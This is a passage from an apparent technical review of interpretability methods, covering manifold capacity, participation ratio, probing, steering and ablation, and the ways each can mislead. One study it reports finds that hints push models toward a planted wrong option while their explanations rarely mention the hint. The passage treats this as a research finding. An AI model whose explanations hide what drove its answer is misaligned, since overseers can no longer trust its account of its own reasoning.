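| Weights | ImageNet | Effective dimension | Utility | Car models | Aircraft | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 77.95% | 11.06 | 0.933 | 53.9% | 42.8% | 92.3% |
| Newer | 80.88% | 8.60 | 0.909 | 40.6% | 25.9% | 93.1% |

If both sets of weights had the same effective radius, the earlier capacity formula would give the newer weights about 25% higher capacity. The newer weights are better on ImageNet but much worse on cars and aircraft.

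The published scores cover 14 architectures for which there was a prediction. The prediction favored the older weights for 13 of them and the newer weights for one. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

That contrast makes the markers look better than they are. If the more accurate weights win only 37% of the time, always choosing the older, less accurate weights would be right about 63% of the time without using any geometry. On the 126 comparisons with a prediction, this rule would have been right in 85, or 67%. The markers' seven extra successes all come from Wide ResNet-50, the only architecture for which they favored the newer weights. Making no prediction for the other six architectures was also useful, because the published percentages imply that the older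 weights won only about half the time there.

Other markers did about as well. Neural collapse, numerical rank, the participation ratio and various pairs of markers were right 62% to 76% of the time, so the result supports geometric markers in general more than it supports effective dimension and utility specifically. The method failed for the largest vision transformer, ViT-H/14, where it favored the older weights and was right on only one of the nine datasets.

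The type of dataset mattered in the way Kornblith and colleagues' work would suggest. The newer weights did better on pet breeds for 11 of these 14 architectures, but on car models for only three. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, both sets of weights led to similar final accuracy, although networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

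In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) found that a label-free measure of effective dimension is related to accuracy on ImageNet itself across 52 pretrained ImageNet models. Studies of transfer therefore need to compare models of similar accuracy, or they may just rediscover that more accurate models have different geometry. In *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, An and Du (2026) used a measure of structure instead of class separation to predict how well language models handle new combinations of familiar parts.

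### Equal geometry, unequal accuracy

A language model's answer depends on whether its activations separate the possible answers along the directions its output layer uses. The output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and a fixed vector for that token, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely next one. A probe or a capacity calculation, by contrast, can use any direction that separates the classes.

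In the earlier example of four points on a line, class A is at 1 and 2, class B is at −1 and −2, and the model answers "A" whenever the value is positive. If a change in the prompt flips the sign of every activation, the model gets all four points wrong, even though the margin and capacity stay the same and a retrained probe still scores 100%.

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found something similar in a real model. They asked it to label the emotion in a sentence as joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. Some prompts listed the categories in an instruction, and others gave only labeled example sentences. The researchers measured manifold capacity at the prompt's last token, just before the model answers.

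With five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on the choice of examples. Capacity at the final layer hardly changed, and its profile across layers was nearly identical for the five best and five worst prompts. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the bad prompts left the representations of the emotions well separated but badly aligned with the output layer.

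This inference is fairly strong because little besides the output layer's calculation happens between the final layer and the answer. The lowest scores also support it. Random guessing among five equally common emotions would score 0.2, so a model that scores below 0.1 must be systematically favoring wrong labels or writing words that aren't among the five. Training a probe on the final activations from the worst prompts would test this more directly.

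Prompts with higher capacity could have lower accuracy. The instruction alone gave better accuracy than prompts with five or fewer examples, but its capacity was lower, even than that of the prompts that failed.

Kirsanov and colleagues also changed the labels in the examples. When they consistently swapped the emotion words, labeling joyful sentences "Anger", for instance, the model scored poorly on both the swapped and the original labels. Capacity stayed close to its value with correct labels, which again points to the output layer. When they replaced the words with arbitrary letters, capacity at the last token was much lower, so the activations themselves separated the emotions less well. Low accuracy can therefore come from either the output layer or the activations, and capacity helps distinguish the two.

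Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a related gap between the answers a network gives and the information in its activations. Networks that had memorized incorrect training labels did badly on the true labels of new inputs, but a separate decoder applied to their internal activations did substantially better.

### Middle layers that the output layer can't read

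The gap between the information in a language model's activations and what its output layer can use is often largest in the middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that activations from these layers often work better than those from the last layer on many tasks other than next-token prediction.

*Capacity without Access* (2026) explains geometrically why a model's middle layers can seem to contribute little to its predictions. It distinguishes how rich a layer's activations are from how accessible they are, meaning how well they line up with the directions that affect the output. The middle layers' activations were rich but only weakly aligned with those directions. Adding a path that carried these activations directly to the output layer changed the model's behavior in ways that suggested the problem was poor access rather than missing information.

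The word "capacity" in that title refers to how broadly the activations' variance spreads across directions, regardless of class labels, and not to manifold capacity.

Weak alignment with the output layer is not necessarily a fault in a middle layer, since its activations mostly feed the next layers. Oskin (2026) argues in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that weak alignment is useful because attention averages information from many tokens. If that information lay along the output directions, the averaging would blend predictions meant for different positions.

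Oskin tested this on 12-layer language models of about 125 million parameters by rotating the information that attention carries. A 10-degree rotation toward the output directions increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The two rotations did almost equal damage when each token kept its own rotated information without averaging, so the harm came from the averaging, as the argument requires.

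### Forcing every layer to be readable

Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer's activations toward the directions of the final prediction. This makes intermediate layers readable through the output layer, which helps methods that stop a model early to save computation. In other models, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through. Training kept the first half of the layers away from the output directions and pushed the second half toward them. One version of the rotation only paired coordinates, while the other mixed all of them.

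The table compares these models with ones trained in the usual way. Effective dimension here is the participation ratio, averaged over the first seven layers. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training | Usable runs | Effective dimension | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 26.6% | 19.2 |
| Every layer readable | 6 of 15 | 14 | 25.8% | 19.5 |
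| Rotation in pairs | 9 of 9 | 30 | 26.0% | 19.2 |
| Rotation of all coordinates | 7 of 8 | 54 | 25.7% | 19.3 |

Effective dimension varied almost fourfold, while the benchmark scores barely differed. The ordinary and readable models also scored about the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar.

The models scored equally but reached their answers in very different ways. In the ordinary models, the MLP layers together added about 255 to the score of the predicted token, and attention contributed almost nothing. In the models with readable layers, the MLP layers added about 9,100 and attention subtracted about 8,100, so the two contributions nearly canceled and the answer depended on the remainder.

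The models' equal quality depends on how Oskin applied the pressure. At the same strength, a different penalty on mismatches between each layer's predicted probabilities and the final ones lowered LAMBADA accuracy to 19.1% and raised perplexity to 22.0. The averages also exclude failed runs. Training succeeded in all nine runs with the paired rotation, compared with five of nine ordinary runs. The paired rotation may have made training more reliable, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

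None of these benchmarks involves training a new classifier on frozen activations, the test on which the image networks with equal accuracy differed. Probing the middle layers of Oskin's models for properties they weren't trained to label would show whether a model with 14 effective dimensions has lost distinctions that a model with 54 still encodes.

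## When do geometric measures mislead?

Geometric measures mislead when a score changes even though the network still represents the concept the same way, or when a striking pattern would appear for almost any labels. A score can change with the number of items, the width of the layer, the position of the origin, the units of each coordinate and the choice of inputs. Some patterns, such as nearly perpendicular directions, arise in high-dimensional spaces even when the vectors are random.

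### What "no free parameters" leaves out

Chun and colleagues recommend manifold capacity partly because it has no free parameters. This removes some sources of error that affect probes, such as the choice of penalty and stopping time. But capacity still depends heavily on which activations the researcher includes.

In the earlier example, a concept shifts one entry by ±20 while every entry varies with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives approximate critical dimensions for this example with different samples and widths.

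| Items | Width of layer | Critical dimension, real labels | Critical dimension, shuffled labels | Capacity, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 14 | 32 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 27 | 128 | 0.074 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 44 | 512 | 0.045 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 12 | 128 | 0.17 |

More items lower the capacity because each one adds a condition the weight vector must meet. Dividing by the shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this. With 64 items, shuffled labels need 2.3 times as many dimensions as real ones, but with 1,024 items they need almost 12 times as many.

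The wider layer has a lower capacity because it contains more unrelated variation around the same shift. The lower capacity correctly reflects how hard the concept is to find along random directions, but it does not show that the narrower network represents the concept more strongly.

The margin between randomly labelled points depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of points. For 256 points, Gardner's formula gives a margin of about 0.03 times a typical point's norm in 256 dimensions, and 0.06 times in 4,096. A larger sample also has a smaller margin, even if the boundary stays fixed. If points lie on average 4 units from the boundary with a standard deviation of 1, the nearest of 10 is about 2.5 units away and the nearest of 1,000 is about 0.8.

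The participation ratio has the opposite problem, since small samples make it too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived the approximation

1/measured ≈ 1/items + 1/neurons + 1/true.

If the true dimension is 100 in a layer with 4,096 entries, the usual estimate is about 81 with 483 items and about 32 with 48 items. The bias comes from terms in the calculation that use the same item more than once, so a corrected estimator averages only over terms with different items. It was tested on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low but still showed the overall rise and fall across layers.

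The bias is small when the dimension is low. In the reasoning experiments, the participation ratio stayed around 10 with 256 items, and the true value calculated from the formula is about 10.4.

### The origin and the units

The capacity formula uses only hyperplanes through the origin, so adding the same vector to every activation can change the capacity. Suppose the concept's entry in the 256-item example is around 120 for True and 80 for False, instead of 20 and −20. The classes are as far apart as before, and a probe with a constant term works equally well, but the capacity falls from 0.074 to about 0.016, the value for random labels. An offset perpendicular to the concept has a much smaller effect, raising the critical dimension by at most about one.

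Subtracting the overall mean fixes this if the classes are the same size. If there are nine True items at +20 for every False item at −20, the overall mean is 16, so centring leaves the True items only 4 units above zero and the capacity is about 0.022. Subtracting the midpoint between the two class means would restore the original value. Another solution is to include the constant term in the definition of capacity, as *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) does for a version that applies to predicting a continuous quantity.

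Centering also affects the participation ratio. A cloud with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions has a ratio of 10. If its center lies 10 units from the origin in an eleventh direction and the researcher doesn't subtract the mean, the ratio is 1.2.

Standardizing the coordinates, by dividing each by its standard deviation, can also mislead because it makes capacity depend on the choice of axes. Capacity doesn't normally change when the points are rotated. In the earlier four-point example, with horizontal positions of ±10 and heights of ±1, the capacity was 1.39 and the scaled margin 0.10. Standardizing moves the points to (±1, ±1), which raises the capacity to 2.00 and the scaled margin to 0.71. But if we first rotate the original points by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same spread, so standardizing changes neither value.

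### Which inputs represent the concept

A researcher studying "for" loops has to decide how long the code should be, what surrounds each loop and what to compare it with. Wilam measured how much such choices affect profiles of individual neurons. A profile records how much more each neuron responds to a token in its grammatical role than to the same token elsewhere.

Wilam generated two sets of prompts from the same recipe and used the difference between their profiles as a unit of noise. Changing the proportions of features such as nesting and nearby constructs moved the profile by a median of 2.34 units, and by less than one unit for only 4 of 188 constructs. The mix of inputs therefore affected the profile more than random sampling did, and resampling from the same recipe would not reveal the problem.

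The choice of comparison prompts also affects the result. For the "with" statement, the comparison prompts contained a different mix of neighboring constructs from the main prompts, and correcting this moved the profile by 5.50 units.

These results concern neurons, but the same issue applies to capacity, because more varied prompts add unrelated variation, which lowers capacity. Like probe accuracy, capacity can also rise because of a shortcut, such as a word that occurs mostly in one class.

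### When the unit shrinks

Wilam's standardized profiles divide each neuron's response by its spread on typical code. Over training, the standardized size of the profile rose for 144 of 169 constructs, while the raw size fell for 148, because the spread also shrank. If a neuron's response falls from 4 to 3 while its spread falls from 2 to 1, its standardized response rises from 2 to 3.

The "for" loop shows how different the two histories can look:

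| Training tokens | Raw size | Standardized size |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 84 billion | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2,034 billion | 96.0 | 251.5 |

The response appears to grow slightly in the last column, but its raw size almost halved. Wilam's rule is to judge size in raw units.

Raw units can also mislead. In this model, each neuron's activation is the product of two branches, one of which is linear. Halving the linear branch's weights and doubling the weights applied to the neuron's activation would halve every raw response, but the standardized response and the model's output would stay the same. A claim that a response has grown or shrunk is therefore safest when both measures agree, and here they usually didn't.

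### Patterns that high dimensions produce

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes two patterns in the vectors that language models use to score output words. Categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a polytope, the general term for shapes like triangles and tetrahedra. The difference between the vectors for a broad concept and a narrower one, such as animal and bird, is perpendicular to the vector for the broad concept.

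*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both patterns occur almost everywhere. It reports them even for random concepts and for the random output vectors of an untrained model, where they should not appear.

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space can form a nearly regular polytope by chance. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so four random vectors of length 1 are all about 1.41 apart and their tetrahedron is almost regular.

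The perpendicular steps can arise from averaging. Suppose each word has a random vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Let *p* be the average for 100 animal words and *c* the average for the 20 of them that are birds. Then

*c · p* = 1/100 and *p · p* = 1/100, so (*c − p*) · *p* = 0.

The difference between the bird and animal vectors is exactly perpendicular to the animal vector, even though the vectors contain no information about animals. This happens only because the bird words are a subset of the animal words.

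In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added two in a revised version. One gives each concept a random parent. The cosines were then no longer zero, which Park takes as evidence that the right angles are not just an effect of high dimension. The averaging example casts doubt on this inference. If the 20 bird words are compared with 100 unrelated words, random vectors give a cosine of −0.41, so this baseline would differ from zero even if the geometry were trivial. (Park and colleagues estimate their vectors in a more elaborate way, so the exact values would differ.)

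The second baseline shuffles the vectors among the words. This is a better test of the right angles because it keeps the narrower sets of words inside the broader ones but breaks the link between each word's vector and its meaning. If the right angles remain, the nesting is enough to explain them.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses an even more specific control. It takes small trees of 15 related concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and compares the main directions of their vectors with those a theory predicts. Two random sets of seven directions in a 15-dimensional space would overlap by 7/15, or 47%, on average. One control replaces the vectors with those of other concepts in the vocabulary. The more specific one keeps the same 15 vectors but shuffles their places in the tree, which removes the hierarchy and preserves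 all the similarities between vectors.

### Similar accuracy, different magnitudes

Geometric results can also depend on how researchers fit the probes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.2 1B represents the average of a long list of random numbers. The researchers trained probes to distinguish nine averages from 300 to 700, and test accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. The probes' directions changed smoothly with the average, so one could estimate a direction for 350 from the trained directions for neighboring averages.

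An independent replication in 2026 found the same smooth pattern and nearly the same accuracy, but the estimated directions matched the trained ones much less closely than the original study reported. This discrepancy remained with other probes, layers and estimation methods, and also with the original code. Its cause is still unknown.

The replication also examined a reported drop at the last layer in the number of dimensions that the probe directions span. The drop appeared when the probes were trained with AdamW and disappeared with L-BFGS, an optimizer that gets closer to the minimum of the loss. Standardizing the activations partly brought the drop back. At least part of this apparent change in the model's geometry therefore came from how the probes were fitted.

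### Curved concepts

Linear probes and manifold capacity both measure only what a hyperplane can separate, so they can miss nonlinear structure. Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 3 with the same center. Distance from the center distinguishes the classes perfectly, but the best straight line classifies only about 70% of the points correctly. Capacity can't reveal the structure either, because no hyperplane separates the classes.

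A linear probe can separate activations accurately without revealing that they lie along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes could distinguish activations for different averages almost perfectly, even though the activations lie along a curved path. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 performed progressively worse on pairs farther along the path.

The curve matters when researchers try to change what the model predicts. If two points on a circle of radius 1 are 120 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.5 from the center, well inside the circle. Similarly, when Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations in a straight line from 300 toward 700, the model's predictions became too spread out by the time the average prediction reached 500. Following the curve largely avoided this, and the replication confirmed the difference.

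Curvature can also make more information available to a linear probe. A hyperplane can separate the 1980s from the decades on both sides if the representations of years lie along a curve, but not if they lie along a straight line. Modell (2026) uses this connection in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* to find curved representations.

An ordinary regression probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns the target. It looks for a smooth function *f* of the concept's value *z*, together with weights *w* and a constant *b*, that minimize

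Σ (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w · hᵢ* − *b*)² + penalties for large weights and for a rough *f*.

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise *f* = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The probe then finds more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction in activation space for each function, and together these directions trace the curve.

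Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. For dates, the most predictable function was close to the year, but others approximately separated the decades. For places, many functions picked out individual states, and the best one was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. A probe for latitude and longitude alone would not have revealed these state-level functions.

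Adding vectors from the date curve to the activations also changed the release years the model gave. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and gone by layer 20. The functions remained about as predictable in the later layers as in the middle ones, so the later activations still contained the dates. But changing those activations at that token no longer affected the answer, perhaps because attention had already passed the information to other tokens.

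The Manifold Probe removes only part of the blind spot. It finds only functions that are linear in the activations, so it would also fail on the two circles. It may need tens of thousands of examples, and testing on held-out data is essential because its target is flexible. Modell suggests reducing the number of dimensions first when data are scarce, but keeping only the directions with the most variance could discard a weak signal that the model uses.

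### Controls for each measure

Recomputing a measure with shuffled labels shows what value it takes when the labels carry no information. Wilam tested 31 constructs this way, and for each one the profile with real labels was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles with shuffled labels.

Measuring an untrained network shows how much of a pattern comes from the inputs and the architecture. Profiles from Wilam's two sets of prompts had a cosine of about 0.71 in untrained networks and at least 0.98 in trained ones, so a fairly repeatable pattern is not evidence that the network learned it.

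Repeated draws of the inputs show how much a result varies by chance if the draws are independent enough. Wilam's two sets shared their basic code patterns, so the difference between them underestimated the error. Correcting for this difference gave impossible agreement scores above 1 for about 150 of 188 constructs. Wilam instead calculated intervals by resampling the patterns.

Sample sizes have to match across the layers, checkpoints or models being compared. The table lists the most useful comparisons for each measure.

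| Measure | Shuffled control | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold capacity | shuffle labels; expect about 4 ÷ number of items if the layer is at least that wide | same number of items, centring and scaling; untrained network; new inputs |
| Scaled margin | shuffle labels; expect a small positive margin | same number of items and width; untrained network; new inputs |
| Participation ratio | none for all activations together, since labels don't affect it | same number of items or the corrected estimator; untrained network; new inputs |
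| Right angles and polytopes | shuffle vectors among words, keeping the sets nested | untrained network; different words for each concept |
| Size of a response | shuffle labels; expect only sampling noise | raw and standardized size; untrained network; new inputs |
| Curves from the Manifold Probe | shuffle concept values; expect no accuracy on test data | same number of items; untrained network; new inputs |

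## How should a claim about what a model represents be checked?

The right check depends on what the claim means. "The model represents X" can mean that information about X is present in the activations, that it is easy to read out, that it is specific to X, that it has changed, or that the model uses it. High probe accuracy is direct evidence only that the information is present.

| Claim | What supports it | What is not enough | Control |
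|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | accuracy on held-out items | training accuracy | shuffled labels; always guessing the most common label |
| It is easy to read out | accuracy after training on few examples; description length; manifold capacity | accuracy near 100% with plenty of training data | same number of items and same layer width |
| It is specific to this concept | a score that stays the same when only a related attribute changes | held-out accuracy or AUC | edits that change neither attribute; training data in which the two are uncorrelated |
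| It has changed | the same measure on the same inputs at both stages, compared with its noise | accuracy at its ceiling | a second draw of inputs; both raw and rescaled values |
| The model uses it | a change in the output after an intervention on the activations | accuracy, margin or capacity | equally large edits along a direction fitted to shuffled labels |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses some requests to show that different tests support different claims. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing the refusals, because an earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses,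 the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, though other layers may matter too and the effect may not extend to new kinds of prompts.

### Accurate probes can track a related attribute

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one also responds to something other than its target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a minimal example, which we can apply to restaurant reviews. Let *T* be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and let *N* record the opinion of the food in the same way. One probe's score is *T* and the other's is *T* + 0.5*N*. The second probe gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both probes therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticizes it, and both have an AUC of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when the opinion of the food changes.

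Klein calls an unwanted attribute such as *N* a nuisance, and measures a probe's sensitivity to it as the average change in score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. The sensitivities in the example are 0 and 0.5.

In a synthetic test, Klein built 256-dimensional vectors of the form

*x* = *Tu* + *Nv* + noise,

where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1 for the target and the nuisance. A probe can become sensitive to the nuisance in two ways, and both are easy to calculate for the mean difference:

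- The target and nuisance may be correlated in the training data. If they agree in 90% of examples and *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the class means differ by *u* + 0.8*v*, which gives a sensitivity of 0.8. Klein measured about 0.75 for the standard probes.
- The vectors *u* and *v* may overlap. If the training data are uncorrelated, the class means differ by *u* alone, but adding *v* to an activation still moves the score by *u · v*. The sensitivity equals the cosine between the two vectors.

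Klein varied the overlap with uncorrelated training data. Sensitivity rose by between 0.83 and 0.87 for the standard probes, while their AUC changed by at most 0.03. The noise in this test was strong, so the nuisance added only slightly to the variation that already made the classes hard to separate. This probably explains why AUC changed so little.

A probe can avoid the overlap by ignoring the direction *v*, but it then loses part of its signal. If the cosine between *u* and *v* is 0.8, only 60% of the length of *u* is perpendicular to *v*.

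The same problem appears in real text. Klein trained probes on two language models, using data in which the target and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time, then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. The table covers the probes on Qwen2.5-7B whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUC | Equivalent probes | Nuisance sensitivity |
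|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | first-person wording | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Negative product review | words such as "not" | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |

For all nine service probes, reversing only the opinion of the food changed the service score by more than half the gap between good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect, with median changes of 0.01 to 0.06. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive: the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

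First-person wording is a useful test because it has almost no connection to sentiment in ordinary reviews, appearing in 66% of negative ones and 68% of positive ones. The probes still came to rely on it when the training sample linked the two, so the problem was in the training data. With uncorrelated training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, although the service probes remained somewhat sensitive to food.

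Klein also found a simple remedy, choosing the probe that does best on development examples where the target and nuisance disagree. The candidates included probes trained after removing the nuisance direction. This choice reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered AUC by only 0.002. The method requires labels for the nuisance, so it can't protect against an attribute that nobody labeled.

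These experiments show what the probe's score responds to in a text. They don't test whether the model itself confuses service with food.

### Shared directions in arithmetic

The arithmetic study mentioned earlier, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tests specificity in a setting where every relevant quantity is known. It covers 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products, at five layers of three language models. Of the 1,620 combinations of concept, layer and model, 1,445 were decodable.

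"Decodable" has a weaker meaning here than in most probing studies. The researchers averaged the activations for each value of a concept and tested whether these averages differed more than they would if the labels were shuffled. A concept could pass this test even if a probe predicted it poorly on new problems.

The directions for 78% to 91% of concept pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product of the units digits is 21, which determines both the final digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the carry could therefore succeed by detecting the 21.

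The researchers therefore fitted curves such as helices to the activations for each concept, removed the directions of related concepts, and fitted the curves again. They called a shape "owned" if the evidence for it grew after the removal and "inherited" otherwise. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries were owned, but a quantity that other quantities fully determine is unlikely to pass such a test. The low share therefore partly reflects arithmetic itself and the researchers' choice of related concepts.

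A shape's specificity also did little to predict whether the model used it. Intervening on a shape's directions had a clear effect on the answer's score for 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four of the study's criteria, which were decodability, a well-supported shape, ownership and an effect on the output.

Overlap between concept directions may also affect the model's accuracy. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found that language models made more mistakes when a task combined two concepts with similar directions, such as a fact and the language of the question. This is a correlation, so the similar directions may not have caused the mistakes.

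### Is a change larger than the noise?

To claim that a representation has changed, we need to know how much the measure varies when nothing has changed. Wilam estimated this noise from two draws of prompts. In units of that noise, OpenCoder's neuron profiles 1,000 training steps apart typically differed by 8.56 at the start of the record and by 3.56 at 84 billion tokens. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the changes, even between neighboring checkpoints.

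Claims about where a change occurs need a similar check. When Wilam left the last layer out of the comparison, the layer with the largest response changed for 41% of the constructs, so Wilam compared all layers together.

### Removing a direction

The most direct test of whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. In its simplest form, the researcher trains a probe, scales its weight vector to a length of 1 to get *ŵ*, and runs the model again with

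*h′* = *h* − (*h · ŵ*)*ŵ*

in place of *h* at that layer. The later layers then compute the answer from the altered activation.

Removing a probe's direction from the activations often fails to remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with an example in which an activation stores a label twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the label is still there, and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the model depends on the label. Neither result shows whether the model needs the information.

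In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a stronger test called amnesic probing. The researcher removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then measures the model's behavior. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 work found that probe accuracy need not correlate with a property's importance for the task.

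Jiang compared the two tests on small networks of five architectures. One task was to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and another was to combine a sequence of permutations. Removing one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions, chosen by repeated probing, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 4%.

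In most of these cases, Jiang intervened at the last layer and the probe's target was the answer itself. The network must compute its answer from those activations, so the large drop is expected. The more useful finding is that the single-direction test missed this dependence.

Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions is essential when a test removes much of a layer. On a third task, which tracked the depth of nested brackets, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer reduced above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%. Removing 32 directions gave a clearer result, at least for the transformer, which lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy when the probe's directions were removed and 4% when random ones were.

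A plateau in probe accuracy can also distort the result of a causal test. On the bracket task, probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the researcher broke the tie. For one architecture, the selected layer was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in Chameleon-7B, where a full probe was at its ceiling in every layer but the causal effect was localized around layer 5.

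Even complete removal only prevents linear probes from recovering the information. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe scored at chance after the removal, but the network still solved the task.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations and tests whether the output changes as expected for that concept. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tried this on three video-generation models. The researchers trained a probe for the direction of motion, then added its "rightward" vector in runs where an object would otherwise have rolled left. The object often rolled right instead, more often than when the prompt asked for rightward motion. Adding the "leftward" vector never reversed the motion, so the effect depended on the vector's sign, not just on the activations being disturbed.

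Steering along an accurate probe's direction doesn't always work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven language models along probe directions for hallucination, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations corrected any false answers. The direction may only correlate with hallucination, or the intervention may have been too crude. The direction may also encode the model's uncertainty, in which case shifting it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

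Choosing the direction differently may not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways to raise the share of correct answers, and none worked consistently on new questions. One method increased its reward during training but then did no better than a random direction of the same size.

### A control with scrambled labels

A random direction can be too easy a baseline. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the hint that caused that answer. The prompts said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models gave that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

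In the strongest case, the researcher found a direction that predicted the hint very well on new items (*R*² = 0.95). In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction changed the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the hint named.

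This is likely because fitting any labels to real activations favors directions along which the activations vary, and the model may be sensitive to changes along them. Fitting scrambled labels still favors these directions, even though the labels no longer track the concept.

Eftekharizadeh concluded that use of the hint was "not established". The explanations may still depend on the hint, because the model could use it in another layer, along other directions or in a nonlinear form.

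### Ablating neurons and features

Researchers can also switch off individual neurons. Wilam did this in OpenCoder with the carriers of 16 Python constructs, which are the neurons that respond most to each construct. At the end of training, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. The difference varied widely. For "try" statements it was 5.95 nats, from a starting loss of 0.088, which is enough to lower the typical probability of the correct token from about 92% to 0.2%. Removing the carriers raised the loss by more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but by more than all 320 random sets for only eight. The evidence is therefore stronger for the constructs as a group than for many of them individually.

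The size of the effect also depends on how Wilam chose the neurons. Wilam compared each neuron's response with its ordinary activity, measured separately for different kinds of tokens and positions. With a single measure of ordinary activity for all positions, the median extra loss was 0.73 nats instead of 0.40.

Removing random sets of neurons doesn't test whether the damage is specific to the construct. The neurons that respond most to "for" loops tend to respond to many other constructs too, so removing them could damage the model's handling of Python in general. Removing another construct's neurons would be a better control.

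The known failure of this test came from using carriers identified too early in training. Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers in the final model, and removing the whole earlier set from that model did no detectable damage beyond that of removing random neurons. Someone who tested only the earlier set might wrongly conclude that the model no longer depended on neurons specific to the construct.

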